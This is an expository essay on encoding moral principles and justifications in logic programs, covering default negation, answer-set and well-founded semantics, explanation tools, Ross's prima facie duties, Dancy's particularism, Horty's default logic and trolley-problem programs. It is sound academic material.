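# Representing moral justification in logic programs

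## What a moral justification is, and how a logic program derives a conclusion

A logic program is a set of if-then rules from which a computer derives conclusions. Researchers in machine ethics, a field that aims to give autonomous systems some capacity for moral decisions, have used such programs to represent moral principles as rules and the details of a case as facts. The computer then derives a moral verdict, such as "this act is impermissible", and records the steps that led to it. Anyone who asks why can look up which rule applied, which facts triggered it and which exceptions the program checked. Whether those steps amount to a moral justification depends on distinctions philosophers have drawn about what a justification is.

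### Three answers to "why?"

Suppose a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks, and an observer judges that she was right to do so. Asked why the minister was right, one person might answer that the observer had just read a newspaper column in favour of the tax, another that the minister's husband owns a company that makes low-sugar drinks, and a third that the tax will reduce child obesity.

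All of these can be true together, but they play different roles. The newspaper column is a cause of the observer's judgement. The husband's profits are the minister's motive. Only the effect on children counts in favour of the tax, which makes it what philosophers call a normative reason. The example of the minister and her husband comes from Alvarez and Way's *Reasons for Action* (2016) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They point out that one fact can be both a motive and a normative reason, since a better minister would have introduced the tax because it reduces obesity. A justification of a verdict consists of the normative reasons someone offers for it.

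Even a complete explanation of an action may not justify it, as Shakespeare's Othello shows. Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes that she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, and her supposed infidelity motivates him. But nothing favours the killing, because she was faithful, and infidelity would hardly favour murder anyway.

Judgements have causes of this kind too. Richardson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003), describes experiments in which people held firm moral intuitions they could not defend. In other experiments, the order in which people read hypothetical cases affected their judgements of them, even when those people were professional philosophers. The order partly caused their judgements, but nobody would offer it as a reason for them. A record of the steps by which a program reached a verdict is likewise, to begin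 with, a record of what caused the output.

Normative reasons also conflict. A speaker may have a reason to tell a joke, because it is funny, and a reason to keep quiet, because it will embarrass someone. If the embarrassment outweighs the fun, the speaker ought not to tell the joke. If neither reason defeats the other, the speaker may tell it but has no duty to. Some philosophers hold that reasons can also be defeated without being outweighed. On their view, when an act would take an innocent life, that fact silences the reasons in favour of the act, so there is nothing left to weigh. A notation for moral justification therefore needs a way for one consideration to support a conclusion and another to remove that support. Logic programs have one, as an example about a library will show.

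### Facts, rules and queries

A rule has the form "head if body". The body is a list of conditions, and the head is true if all of them are. A fact is a rule with no body, so its head is true unconditionally. A query is a question that the computer tries to answer from the rules and facts. Lifschitz introduces these ideas in *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming* with a program in Prolog, a logic programming language. The program's one rule makes a country "large" if its population exceeds that of the United Kingdom. Four facts give populations in millions: France 65, Germany 83, Italy 61, the United Kingdom 64. When asked for a large country, the system returns France, then Germany, and then reports that there are no more.

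Exceptions need one more device, default negation. "Not p" holds when the program cannot derive p. Here is a program about a city library, in which "absent" means that the librarians are not at work:

```
open if weekday, not absent.
absent if strike.
weekday.
```

The query is "open". Only one rule has "open" as its head, and its conditions are "weekday" and "not absent". The first holds because the program contains "weekday" as a fact. To check the second, the computer tries to derive "absent". The rule for "absent" requires "strike", which no rule or fact yields, so the attempt fails and "not absent" holds. Both conditions hold, so the library is open, and this chain of rules and facts is the derivation.

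Now add one line:

```
strike.
```

The computer can derive "absent", so "not absent" fails and the program no longer yields "open", even though nobody deleted or corrected anything. This cannot happen in ordinary deductive logic, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added. Logicians call such reasoning monotonic. Reasoning is non-monotonic, or defeasible, when an old conclusion may no longer follow after new information is added.

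Everyday moral principles work much like the rule about the library. Richardson's example is "one should normally help those in dire need". The word "normally" makes the principle useless as a premise in a strict deduction, though people can still use it to decide what to do. Default negation makes the word precise: help if the person is in dire need and no exception is derivable. Each exception can then have its own rule. In the library program, for example, if renovations also keep the librarians away, the programmer adds "absent if renovation" and leaves the rule about opening hours unchanged.

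Under default negation, a negated condition means that the program gives no grounds for believing the thing negated, as Gelfond and Lifschitz explain in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*. "Not absent" therefore does not mean that the librarians are at their desks. If there is a strike and nobody has entered it into the program, the program derives that the library is open. In the same way, a rule that permits an act if it is "not harmful" will permit any act whose harm nobody recorded.

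The other feature is that a rule has a direction. In ordinary logic, "if it is a weekday and the librarians are not absent, the library is open" is equivalent to "if it is a weekday and the library is not open, the librarians are absent". If the second sentence replaces the first in the program and no strike is on record, the program derives that the librarians are absent, because no rule lets it derive that the library is open. Lifschitz makes the same point with abstract formulas. In moral rules, direction corresponds to the burden of proof. Someone who writes "permissible if not shown to be harmful" has decided that an action counts as permissible until it is shown to be harmful.

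### Assumptions and prohibitions

So far the facts came first and the conclusion followed. Often the conclusion comes first: the library is closed, and a visitor wonders why. Finding assumptions that would make an observation follow is called abduction, and the assumptions that a program may make are its abducibles. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, supply the library and give it a neighbour, a museum:

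```
library_closed if weekend.
library_closed if not weekend, absent.
absent if strike.
museum_closed if special_visit.
```

The abducibles are "weekend", "strike" and "special_visit". No rule has any of them as its head, and the program may assume each to be true or false. So "not weekend" is here an assumption too, and failing to derive "weekend" is not enough to establish it. Working backwards from "library_closed", the computer finds two explanations. Either it is the weekend, or it is a working day and there is a strike. Special visits to the museum appear in neither explanation, because no rule connects them with the library.

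Add the rule "absent if renovation", with "renovation" as a further abducible, and a third explanation appears: it is a working day and builders are renovating the library. But suppose that the city permits renovations only at weekends. An integrity constraint expresses this. It is a rule with "false" as its head, and it excludes any solution in which its body is true:

```
false if not weekend, renovation.
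```

Only the first two explanations remain. An abducible can also represent an agent's possible action, and the observation can represent the agent's goal. Abduction is then a search for actions that achieve the goal, and the constraints serve as prohibitions.

### What a program means when its rules go in a circle

The first library program leaves no doubt about what follows from it. Other programs do, and the standard example has two rules:

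```
a if not b.
b if not a.
```

A program can have two rules: Ann staffs the desk ("a") if Ben does not, and Ben staffs the desk ("b") if Ann does not. To derive "a", a computer must first check that "b" cannot be derived, which requires checking whether "a" can be derived. Prolog usually repeats these checks forever.

Gelfond and Lifschitz proposed a test in 1988. Suppose that a certain set of statements is true and everything else is false. Strike out every rule with a condition "not p" where p is in the set, since that condition fails. Delete the negated conditions from the rules that remain, since those conditions hold. What is left contains no negation, so its consequences are not in dispute. If they are exactly the statements in the supposed set, the set passes. Gelfond and Lifschitz called such a set a stable model, and most researchers now call it an answer set. With two statements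 there are only four sets to try:

| Supposed true | Rules left after the deletions | What they generate | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | a. b. | a and b | no |
| a | a. | a | yes |
| b | b. | b | yes |
| a and b | none | nothing | no |

The program has two answer sets, one with Ann at the desk and one with Ben. The philosopher Kit Fine independently reached the same definition, and Lifschitz quotes his description of a "happy hypothesis" as one under which "the posited truths coincide with the generated truths". Some programs have no answer set. If a program's only rule is "p if not p", supposing p false generates p, and supposing p true generates nothing.

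In 1988 Gelfond and Lifschitz considered their definition inapplicable to programs with no stable models or more than one. About a decade later, other researchers began to use programs with several stable models, treating each model as a solution to a problem. In this approach, called answer set programming (ASP), a programmer describes the problem in rules, and software called a solver computes the stable models, or answer sets.

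Van Gelder, Ross and Schlipf (1991), in *The well-founded semantics for general logic programs*, developed the main alternative. It gives every program a single model with three values: true, false and undefined. One can build the model in passes. Begin with nothing settled, mark as false whatever no rule could still support, mark as true whatever then follows, and repeat until a pass changes nothing. Pereira and Saptawijaya work through a program that contains the two circular rules and four others:

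```
a if not b.      c if not d.      p if a.
b if not a.      d if not e.      p if b.
```

No rule has "e" as its head, so the first pass makes "e" false. The second makes "d" true, and the third makes "c" false, after which the process stops. Each of "a" and "b" can be derived only if the other is false, so both stay undefined, as does "p", which depends on them.

Let p stand for "someone is at the desk". In both of the program's answer sets p is true, in one because of Ann and in the other because of Ben. In the well-founded model p has no truth value. An author who wants every conclusion that holds no matter how the open questions are resolved will prefer answer sets. But the justification of p differs between the two answer sets, and the program gives no basis for choosing one. The well-founded model makes p true only when p can be derived from what is already settled. This stricter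 requirement has some merit for someone who cares about reasons as well as conclusions.

There is also a practical consideration in its favour. A query-driven system starts from the question and works backwards through the rules, as in the library examples, without computing a whole model. For this to be safe, the answer must depend only on rules that the search can reach from the query. Logic programmers call this property relevance, and the well-founded model has it. Answer sets do not. Suppose that somebody adds "alarm if not alarm" to the first library program. The rule has nothing to do with opening hours, yet the program now has no answer set at all, and so no answer set in which the library is open. Under the well-founded model "alarm" is undefined and the library is still open. *Dynamic Consistency Checking in Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (2014)

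A paper on query-driven solvers traces the failure to rules that lead back to their own heads through an odd number of negations. Integrity constraints are rules of this kind, so a constraint about the museum can eliminate an answer about the library. A query-driven solver for answer sets must therefore check all such rules as well as the ones the query leads to. Pereira and Saptawijaya build on the well-founded model for this reason, although their procedure must still confirm that a solution violates no constraint.

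### Why researchers brought morality to this format

Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, match the parts of a logic program to parts of moral thinking. In a trolley problem, where an agent can save five people from a runaway trolley by sacrificing one, the abducibles are the available acts, such as diverting the trolley or pushing a man into its path. Integrity constraints first exclude the acts that a moral doctrine forbids. Preferences then rank the remaining acts by their consequences, so the program can favor the greater good. An update adds new information, or a new moral rule that overrides an old one, and works as an exception. Saptawijaya and Pereira use these parts to model the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm used as a means from harm that is a side effect, and contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it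 would be disallowed by principles no one could reasonably reject.

Much of the appeal of logic programs is that readers can check them. Someone who has never programmed can read "open if weekday, not absent" and object to it. The exceptions are written out, so a critic can count them and propose another. Readers can also inspect the derivation line by line, and Pereira and Saptawijaya take some trouble to preserve this. When their system computes what would have happened had some fact been different, it overrides the rule that produced the fact instead of deleting it, partly because a later justification might need that rule.

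They do not set out to defend the doctrines they model or to resolve the dilemmas, on which philosophers themselves disagree. They count a program as successful when its verdicts match those that a doctrine's proponents have argued for. This is a fair test of whether the format can express the doctrine, but it does not support the doctrine itself.

Readability also has limits, because the computer treats "absent" as a string of letters and would treat "intends_harm" the same way. Somebody has to decide that the word fits the case before any derivation begins. In *Reasons and Moral Principles*, Väyrynen takes a rule made famous by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, "No vehicles in the park", and asks whether it covers a Jeep placed there as a war memorial. A program could apply the rule flawlessly once it contained the fact "vehicle(jeep)", but someone would first have to make the harder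 decision of whether to enter that fact.

### When a derivation is also a justification

Return to the minister and her tax. Either of these rules would support the verdict that introducing it was right:

```
right(tax) if reduces_child_obesity(tax), not unfair(tax).
right(tax) if enriches_husband(tax).
```

Given the matching facts, the verdict follows from each rule with equal rigour, and a reader can inspect both derivations. But only one derivation contains a normative reason for the verdict. The logic doesn't distinguish them, because "if" guarantees only that the head follows from the body, not that the body counts in favour of the head. The rule's author has to judge whether it does, and may be wrong.

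A rule can be true without exception and still fail to explain its verdict. Väyrynen shows this with the widely accepted thesis that two acts cannot differ morally unless they, or the worlds in which they occur, also differ in some non-moral way. If the thesis is correct, any act that matches a right act in every non-moral detail, including every detail of its world, must also be right. A rule that listed all these details in its body would never give a wrong verdict. But it would not explain why the act was right, because nearly all of the details are irrelevant, and irrelevant information can ruin an explanation. They would still count as relevant in the logic programmer's sense, because the search must reach every condition in the rule's body.

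The opposite fault is a rule body that contains too little. If "murder" means wrongful killing, then the rule "impermissible if murder" is true but doesn't explain why the act is wrong. A program that applies this rule to the fact "murder" derives a verdict that its author already supplied by entering that fact. This fault is easy to miss because the derivation looks like any other and may take several steps.

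A derivation goes only from rules to a verdict, but on John Rawls's account of moral thinking, people both correct particular judgements in the light of principles and correct principles when the results seem wrong on reflection. Rawls holds that a view is justified by the mutual support of many considerations. Richardson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts for related reasons that anyone will produce a moral theory from which all the answers can be deduced. Particularists, who deny that morality depends on principles at all, would go further and say that the rule in a derivation is at best a useful summary of reasons that hold without it.

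These objections are serious, but they can also count against the justifications people ordinarily give one another, which leave some premises undefended. A man who says "I had promised" has given a reason, and his listener does not usually demand a theory of promising before accepting it. A derivation can likewise justify an act to an audience that accepts its rules, provided that its facts are true. If they are false, it is no better than Othello's reasoning, since only what is actually the case can favour an act.

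A program can derive the right verdict without morally justifying it. A justification also requires that the considerations in the program's rules favour the verdict, that the exceptions are the ones that matter morally, and that the program works out the verdict instead of being given it as a fact.

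## Breaking a promise to help someone: reading reasons and exceptions out of a program

A man has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose. On the way he comes across an accident and can help the victims only by missing the appointment. In *The Right and the Good*, the British philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) had no doubt that the man may break his promise, but he disputed the usual explanation.

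According to G. E. Moore, the man should stop because stopping does more good. Ross replied that people who keep a promise usually think about their past promise and hardly at all about total consequences. He also imagined a man who could do exactly as much good by keeping a promise as by helping someone to whom he had promised nothing. If only the amount of good matters, the man has no reason to prefer either act, but Ross would keep the promise without hesitation. Ross also rejected the view, which he attributed to Kant, that the duty to keep promises never yields to the duty to relieve distress.

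Ross's own explanation is that the man has two prima facie duties, to keep his promise and to relieve distress, and that relieving distress is here "more of a duty". An act is a prima facie duty if it has some feature, such as being the keeping of a promise, that would make it an actual duty if nothing else about the act mattered morally. Ross meant a real consideration that still counts when another outweighs it, and he apologised for the Latin, which suggests a first impression that may prove illusory. Besides fidelity to promises and beneficence, he listed reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, self-improvement and not injuring others, without claiming that the list was complete.

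### Ross's case as a program

In the following program, "must_keep" means that keeping the promise is the man's actual duty, and "released" means that his friend has freed him from the promise.

```
must_keep if promised, not released, not overridden.
overridden if danger, not other_helper.
must_help if danger, not other_helper.
promised.
danger.
```

To find out whether the man must keep his promise, the computer checks the three conditions of the first rule. "Promised" is a fact. Nothing yields "released", so "not released" holds. But "danger" is a fact and nothing yields "other_helper", so the second rule yields "overridden", and the last condition, "not overridden", fails. The program therefore does not derive "must_keep", but it does derive "must_help" by the third rule.

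Now a doctor arrives who can look after the victims:

```
other_helper.
```

The rules for "overridden" and "must_help" both fail, "not overridden" holds, and the program derives "must_keep". One added fact has reversed the verdict.

Moore's theory would need a different rule, such as "must_do(Act) if most_good(Act)". It gives the same verdict as Ross's theory in the accident case, but with a different justification. It gives no verdict in Ross's case where both acts do equal amounts of good, since neither act does the most.

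The program simplifies Ross's view, which was that benevolence comes before a promise only when the good at stake is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. A courier who has promised to deliver a donor kidney should perhaps drive past a minor accident, but this program would require her to stop. The programmer could add conditions about the importance of the promise, the severity of the accident, and so on, but Ross doubted that anyone could complete the list. As Richardson notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross saw no general rules for estimating how stringent one prima facie duty is compared with another, and left the matter to practical judgement. The second rule therefore records the outcome of such a judgement about one sort of case without describing how to make it.

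The program also treats "released" and "overridden" alike, because either one blocks the first rule. For Ross they differ. If the friend has let the man off, nothing remains of the duty, whereas a promise that he breaks for the sake of the victims still counts. Väyrynen notes that outweighed reasons sometimes leave behind a duty to compensate, or grounds for regret. Two rules in place of the first capture this:

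```
prima_facie_keep if promised, not released.
must_keep if prima_facie_keep, not overridden.
```

The program now derives "prima_facie_keep" even when there is an accident, and another rule could use it to derive that the man owes his friend an apology.

### What a proof tree leaves out

A proof tree puts the conclusion at the top, the conditions of the rule that yielded it underneath, and so on down to the facts. For a program without negation, this is a complete record of the derivation. But a negated condition such as "not other_helper" has no derivation to display, because it holds when the search for a proof of other_helper fails.

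The tool xclingo omits such conditions. It draws a graph that links each true atom to the positive conditions of the rule behind it, and accepts the graph as an explanation if it contains no cycles. The whole explanation for "must_help" is "danger". It leaves out the absence of another helper, though changing that fact alone reversed the verdict. *Model Explanation via Support Graphs* (2023) proves that every answer set has at least one explanation of this type, so xclingo can always explain why the true atoms are true, but it cannot explain why "must_keep" is false. Programmers can attach messages in ordinary language to the rules, and a message such as "someone is in danger and nobody else can help" would restore the missing condition. But the programmer has to write the message, and nothing guarantees that it matches the rule.

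Another tool, s(CASP), works backwards from a query and includes the negated conditions. Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026), in *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, a survey of explanation methods for answer set programming, print one of its justifications, for a story about an old donkey that its owner will sell unless it becomes a musician. In the same format, the justification for helping would read roughly as follows:

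```
must_help holds, because
    danger holds, and
    there is no evidence that other_helper holds.
```

### Why a "not" condition held

In *Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics* (2008), Pontelli, Son and Elkhatib introduced off-line justifications, which are graphs that explain false atoms as well as true ones. The survey *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming* (2018) describes their format. A plus sign marks an atom that is true in the answer set, a minus sign marks a false one, and edges run from the head of a rule to atoms in its body.

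True and false atoms need different support, which *Generating explanations for answer set programming applications* (2021) sets out rule by rule. A true atom needs one rule whose conditions all hold. A false atom needs a failure in every rule that could have yielded it, though a single failed condition per rule is enough. Before the doctor arrives, the justification graph for "must_keep" is this:

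```
must_keep  -
    overridden  +          (blocks the only rule)
        danger  +          (fact)
        other_helper  -    (no rule or fact yields it)
```

After she arrives, the graph is different:

```
must_keep  +
    promised  +            (fact)
    released  -            (no rule or fact yields it)
    overridden  -          (its only rule fails)
        other_helper  +    (fact)
```

These graphs contain what a critic of the verdict would ask about, including the exceptions and why they did or did not apply. They can still mislead. Suppose the friend had cancelled the appointment before the accident. Then "released" and "overridden" each block the first rule, and since one failed condition is enough to explain why the rule does not apply, there are two correct graphs. One mentions only the accident, and a man who gave it as his justification would make himself look more self-sacrificing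 than he was.

Circular rules raise a further problem. Suppose that the doctor is only a passer-by, who will help if the man does not. The rule "other_helper if danger, not must_help" then replaces the fact about her in the program. As with the librarians Ann and Ben, the program has two answer sets. The man helps in one, and in the other the doctor helps and the man must keep his promise. The graph for this second verdict ends in "must_help -", but no rule or fact establishes that this atom is false. Pontelli and colleagues' method uses the well-founded model to detect such cases and labels the atom as assumed. The label matters morally because each bystander can construct a valid justification for walking on by assuming that the other will stay.

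A practical complaint concerns size. An off-line justification includes every intermediate step, and *Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation* (2014) warns that for large programs the graphs become hard for people to understand. As of 2026, Eiter and colleagues find many methods and fewer working tools, none of which suits every need. Three of the tools compare as follows:

| Tool | Explains | Does not support |
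|---|---|---|
| s(CASP) | true and false atoms | "or" in rule heads, choice rules, counting and sums, penalties |
| xclingo | true atoms only | counting and sums, penalties |
| xASP2 | true and false atoms | "or" in rule heads, penalties |

Choice rules let the solver pick among options. Weak constraints add a penalty to any answer set in which some condition is true, and the solver looks for the lowest total. They would be a natural way to express Ross's comparison of duties, with a penalty of, for example, 10 for leaving the victims unaided and 1 for missing the appointment. The solver would then recommend helping, but none of these three tools could explain why. Eiter and colleagues know of no method designed to explain why a solution is the best one. They suggest requiring a lower total penalty and then explaining why no solution meets that requirement.

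They also describe a method for answering "why this and not that?" questions. It looks for the smallest change to the program that would have produced the other result, then compares the two derivations. If asked why the man must help instead of keeping his promise, such a method could return the change made by hand above, which was to add another helper, provided the user had listed another helper as something the method may assume.

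### Reasons and the conditions that let them count

Suppose that the friend had extracted the promise with a threat. Most people would say that it does not bind, and a programmer can add the exception:

```
must_keep if promised, not duress, not released, not overridden.
```

Jonathan Dancy holds in *Ethics without Principles* (2004) that conditions like these play different moral roles. The man's promise is what Dancy calls a favourer, because it favours keeping the appointment. The fact that nobody forced him to promise is an enabler, because it allows the promise to be a reason without itself favouring keeping the appointment. If it did favour keeping it, people who had promised nothing would also have a reason to turn up.

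A proof tree does not distinguish a reason from the absence of an exception. "Promised" and "not duress" both appear directly under the conclusion, and the derivation needs both. Someone who read the tree as a list of reasons would conclude that the man has at least four reasons to meet his friend, when his only reason is that he promised.

Cabalar and Fandinno (2016), in *Enablers and Inhibitors in Causal Justifications of Logic Programs*, offer a notation that separates them, or something close to them. In their example, Dr. No pours a drug into James Bond's drink, and the drug causes paralysis unless Bond has had an antidote. MI6 gives him the antidote every day except on holidays, and today is a holiday, so Bond is paralysed. On any other day he would have been fine, yet it would be odd to say that the holiday paralysed him. They call the drug a productive cause. The antidote would have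 been an inhibitor, and the holiday is an enabler because it stopped Bond from getting the antidote.

Their notation gives each rule a label. An asterisk joins conditions that act together, and a dot leads from the conditions to the rule that uses them. One tilde marks an inhibitor, and two mark an enabler. Let r1 be the label of the original rule for "must_keep". When the doctor is present, the justification for keeping the promise is:

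```
(promised * ~~other_helper) . r1
```

This agrees with Dancy. A doctor's presence at an accident removes an obstacle to acting on the reason the man already had to meet his friend, but it is not itself a reason to meet the friend.

The notation also covers the case without the doctor, in which "must_keep" is false. One of the expressions it assigns to "must_keep" is:

```
(promised * ~danger) . r1
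```

In words, the promise would have made it the man's duty to turn up, but the danger prevented this. This is very close to Ross's definition of a prima facie duty, but not quite the same. If the friend had released the man from his promise, the release would appear in the same position as the danger, even though the promise would then create no duty of any kind.

Cabalar and Fandinno's account of enablers differs from Dancy's on his own example, the absence of duress. If nobody threatened the man and no rule yields "duress", the condition "not duress" does not appear in the justification. In their sense, an enabler is something that disables an inhibitor, as the holiday did. A bodyguard who foiled an attempt to threaten the man would be an enabler, but the mere absence of duress is not. They leave such absences out deliberately. A rival method, why-not provenance, includes them, and in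 an example about a gun that misfires when wet, it lists every moment at which nobody spilled water on the gun. Cabalar and Fandinno accept that such lists help in finding errors in a program but regard them as clutter in a causal explanation. For moral purposes, the choice depends on the audience. The friend does not want to hear about every excuse that failed to apply, but someone auditing the program may want that list.

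A deeper mismatch is that the notation classifies a condition as a cause or an enabler according to how the programmer wrote the rule. Suppose the programmer replaces "not duress" with the positive condition "voluntary" and enters "voluntary" as a fact. Nothing has changed morally, but the notation now treats the voluntariness of the promise as a productive cause, on a par with the promise. Cabalar and Fandinno find something similar in a story about an engineer who switches a train to another track. The switch is an enabler of the train's taking that track in one version of the rules, and a cause in another version that they sketch. A programmer who already has Dancy's distinction in mind can preserve it by writing favourers as positive conditions and enablers as negated ones, but nobody can discover from the notation which is which.

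Even then, the condition that the man is the only person who can help would be hard to place. Dancy also allows that some considerations strengthen a reason without being reasons themselves. This condition seems to be one of them, since it makes the victims' need a stronger reason for him to help. A condition in a logic program either holds or fails, so the program has to treat a consideration that strengthens a reason as a requirement for having that reason at all.

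### Horty's defaults

John Horty, a philosopher and logician, builds the idea of a reason into the rule itself. His rules are defaults, of the form "X → Y", where X is a reason for Y. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, restate his definitions. A default theory has a set of facts, a set of defaults, and an ordering that gives some defaults priority over others. A scenario is any selection of the defaults, and it represents the reasons on which an agent might act. Relative to a scenario, a default is

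- triggered, if its premise follows from the facts together with the conclusions of the selected defaults;
- conflicted, if the negation of its conclusion follows from them;
- defeated, if a triggered default of higher priority has a conclusion that, given the facts, contradicts its own.

A default is binding if it is triggered and is neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario is proper if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to it.

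For the promise, the facts are that the man promised, that someone is in danger, and that he cannot both keep the appointment and help. There are two defaults:

```
d1:  promised → keep
d2:  danger → help
```

Default d2 has priority over d1. The facts trigger both defaults in every scenario, so only conflict and defeat need checking:

| Defaults selected | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Proper? |
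|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | d1 | d2 | no |
| d1 | d2 | d1 | none | no |
| d2 | d1 | d1 | d2 | yes |
| d1 and d2 | both | d1 | none | no |

Only the scenario with d2 is proper, so the man ought to help. The procedure resembles Gelfond and Lifschitz's test for answer sets. Default d1 is still triggered, so the promise remains a reason, though a defeated one. In this respect the theory fits Ross's view better than the first program did.

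Without the priority, d1 alone and d2 alone would each be a proper scenario. Horty considers two interpretations. Either the man ought to do each of two things that he cannot do together, which is a genuine dilemma, or he ought only to do one or the other.

Ross's doubt about general rules applies here too. An ordering that always puts danger above promises would make the courier carrying the kidney stop to help someone with a grazed knee. Horty can answer with more specific defaults, or with theories in which the agent reasons about the priorities themselves, and programs can also learn priorities from decided cases. But each of these approaches needs a source for the ordering, and Ross thought the only source was judgement about the case at hand.

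### Does morality need the rules?

Dancy's objection goes further than Ross's. Väyrynen distinguishes two types of principle. An overall principle states what one ought to do, as the rule for "must_keep" does. A contributory principle, like the rule for "prima_facie_keep", states only what some feature contributes to what one ought to do. Kant and Mill believed in overall principles. Ross thought that duties combine in ways too complex for such principles, but he kept the contributory ones. Dancy, a leading particularist, denies that even contributory principles have a fundamental role in morality.

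Dancy's main argument starts from holism about reasons, the claim that a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason for the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts one of his examples. The fact that a statement would be a lie is usually a reason not to make it, but in liar's poker a player generally ought to lie, because otherwise the game is spoiled. If holism is true of every feature, Dancy argues, no principle can state once and for all what lying or promising contributes to whether an act is right.

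Horty's reply is that reasons can vary in this way and still follow general principles. In his theory some defaults take other defaults out of play. One default makes a lie a reason to keep silent, and another removes that default during a game of liar's poker. The lie is then no reason at all, not even a defeated one, and yet both defaults are perfectly general. Default negation achieves much the same in a logic program:

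```
counts_against if lie, not game_requires_lying.
```

This answers the argument from holism as it stands, since here reasons vary from case to case while the rules stay fixed, but it does not refute particularism. A particularist can reply that the exceptions never run out. There are lies to murderers, lies in novels and lies about surprise parties, and no program contains them all. Under default negation, a program that lacks a relevant exception still returns a definite verdict, so an incomplete list can produce wrong verdicts without warning. The generalist may answer that adding an exception improves a principle rather than abandoning it, but a programmer who keeps editing the rules could be described either way.

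Dancy's considered position is also harder to refute. According to Väyrynen, particularists have moved from claiming that there are no true moral principles towards claiming that morality does not depend on them. Horty's theory shows that general rules could generate the variation in reasons, but not that people need such rules to have reasons.

Other critics attack holism itself. *Ethics without reasons?*, a discussion of Dancy's book, distinguishes weak holism, which allows that some reasons never vary, from strong holism, which does not. It argues that Dancy's examples concern reasons that are not ultimate. Perhaps lying matters only because it wrongs the person deceived, and lying at the poker table wrongs nobody. The paper suggests one possible invariable reason, that an act causes suffering to a non-rational being. If that always counts against an act, at least one contributory rule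 needs no "not" conditions, though other reasons may still outweigh the suffering.

### Agents that act on defaults

Baum and colleagues use Horty's theory to control an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions serve its goal. Their imaginary agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent walks into someone on the bridge, that person also falls in.

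The agent has two defaults. If someone is on the bridge, it should wait. If someone is drowning, it should rescue them, and this default has priority. At each step, a module checks whether anyone is on the bridge or drowning. If no single next move would serve both duties, the module adds the fact that the agent cannot do both. It then computes the proper scenarios and blocks every move that does not conform. Both defaults bind when waiting and rescuing are compatible, but only the duty to rescue binds when a person on the bridge stands between the agent and someone drowning. If there are several proper scenarios, the agent picks one at random.

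The agent learns these defaults from a "moral judge". When the agent violates a duty, the judge tells it what it should have done and why, and the agent adds a default or a priority accordingly. Baum and colleagues consider this better than training the agent with moral rewards, which requires someone to put numbers on the moral quality of actions and produces no explicit reasons. The module guarantees only that an action is internally justified, meaning that the reasons the agent has favour it. It does not guarantee external justification, which requires that the reasons there actually are favour the action.

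The 2024 paper contains no tests. Dargasz (2025) produced a first implementation in her master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. She reports that the agent learned its reasons from feedback and acted on the duties it inferred, but that the experiments also exposed limitations. She also discusses the framework's neglect of consequences and their probabilities, which matters if a rescue is unlikely to succeed. A separate module with fixed rules acted as the judge in her tests, so they show that an agent can learn reasons and priorities from a judge, but not whether the judge's priorities are right.

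In Dargasz's example, an agent that learns to put rescue first may push a person off the bridge to reach someone who is drowning. Dargasz considers this arguably sound moral reasoning. Ross held that the duty not to injure others is more binding than the duty to help them, and that in general we may not kill one person to keep another alive. The same agent would probably have learned to wait if Ross had been its judge.

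## The trolley switch and the footbridge: stating or deriving that a killing is intended

A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track in time. Hank can flip a switch to turn the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one man. In a second version, there is no side track, and Ian is on a footbridge above the rails. He can stop the trolley only by shoving a heavy man into its path, which would kill the man. Both belong to a family of dilemmas that goes back to a 1967 article by the philosopher Philippa Foot.

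Each act would kill one person and save five, yet most people judge that Hank may throw the switch and that Ian may not shove the man. The doctrine of double effect would explain the difference: Hank foresees a death that does nothing to save the five, whereas Ian uses the man to save them. In 2007 Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, chose this doctrine for their first moral programs because of tests that Marc Hauser and John Mikhail had devised independently. In those tests, people from varied backgrounds gave much the same verdicts, which fitted the doctrine, though they could not state the rule behind them.

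A program that follows the doctrine must distinguish the two killings. Either its author states which killing is intended, or the program derives this from other facts.

### Constraints before, preferences after

Pereira and Saptawijaya ran their programs in ACORDA, a system that works out where each available action would lead before it selects one. Hank's two options, watching and throwing the switch, are abducibles, and he must take exactly one of them. Slightly simplified, his program is:

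```
human(john).
side_track(john).

train_straight if watch.
end(die(5)) if train_straight.

redirect_train if throw_switch.
kill(1) if human(X), side_track(X), redirect_train.
end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) if redirect_train, kill(N).
```

Here X stands for any individual and N for any number. The atoms that begin with "end" record how the story turns out, and "ni_kill(N)" means that the act kills N people, but not intentionally. The doctrine itself takes three more lines:

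```
false if not observed_end.
false if intentional_killing.
intentional_killing if end(save_men, i_kill(N)).
```

The first constraint makes ACORDA follow every option to some ending. The second excludes any solution that contains an intentional killing, which the last rule identifies by the label "i_kill". A preference then compares the remaining solutions by number of deaths.

If Hank watches, the program derives "end(die(5))". If he throws the switch, it derives "end(save_men, ni_kill(1))". Neither ending contains an intentional killing, so both solutions pass the constraints, and the preference discards watching because five deaths are worse than one. Under the same preference, ACORDA discards throwing the switch if it would kill as many people as watching, so with one person on each track Hank would have to watch.

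Ian's program has the same rules for watching. The rules for shoving are:

```
on_track(X) if shove(X).
stop_train(X) if on_track(X), heavy(X).
kill(1) if human(X), on_track(X).
end(save_men, i_kill(N)) if human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).
```

If Ian shoves John, who is now the heavy man on the bridge, the program derives that John stops the train and dies. The last rule then yields "i_kill(1)", and the constraint excludes this solution. Only watching remains, so the preference has nothing to compare. Because the program applies the constraint before the preference, Ian may not shove John no matter how many people are on the track.

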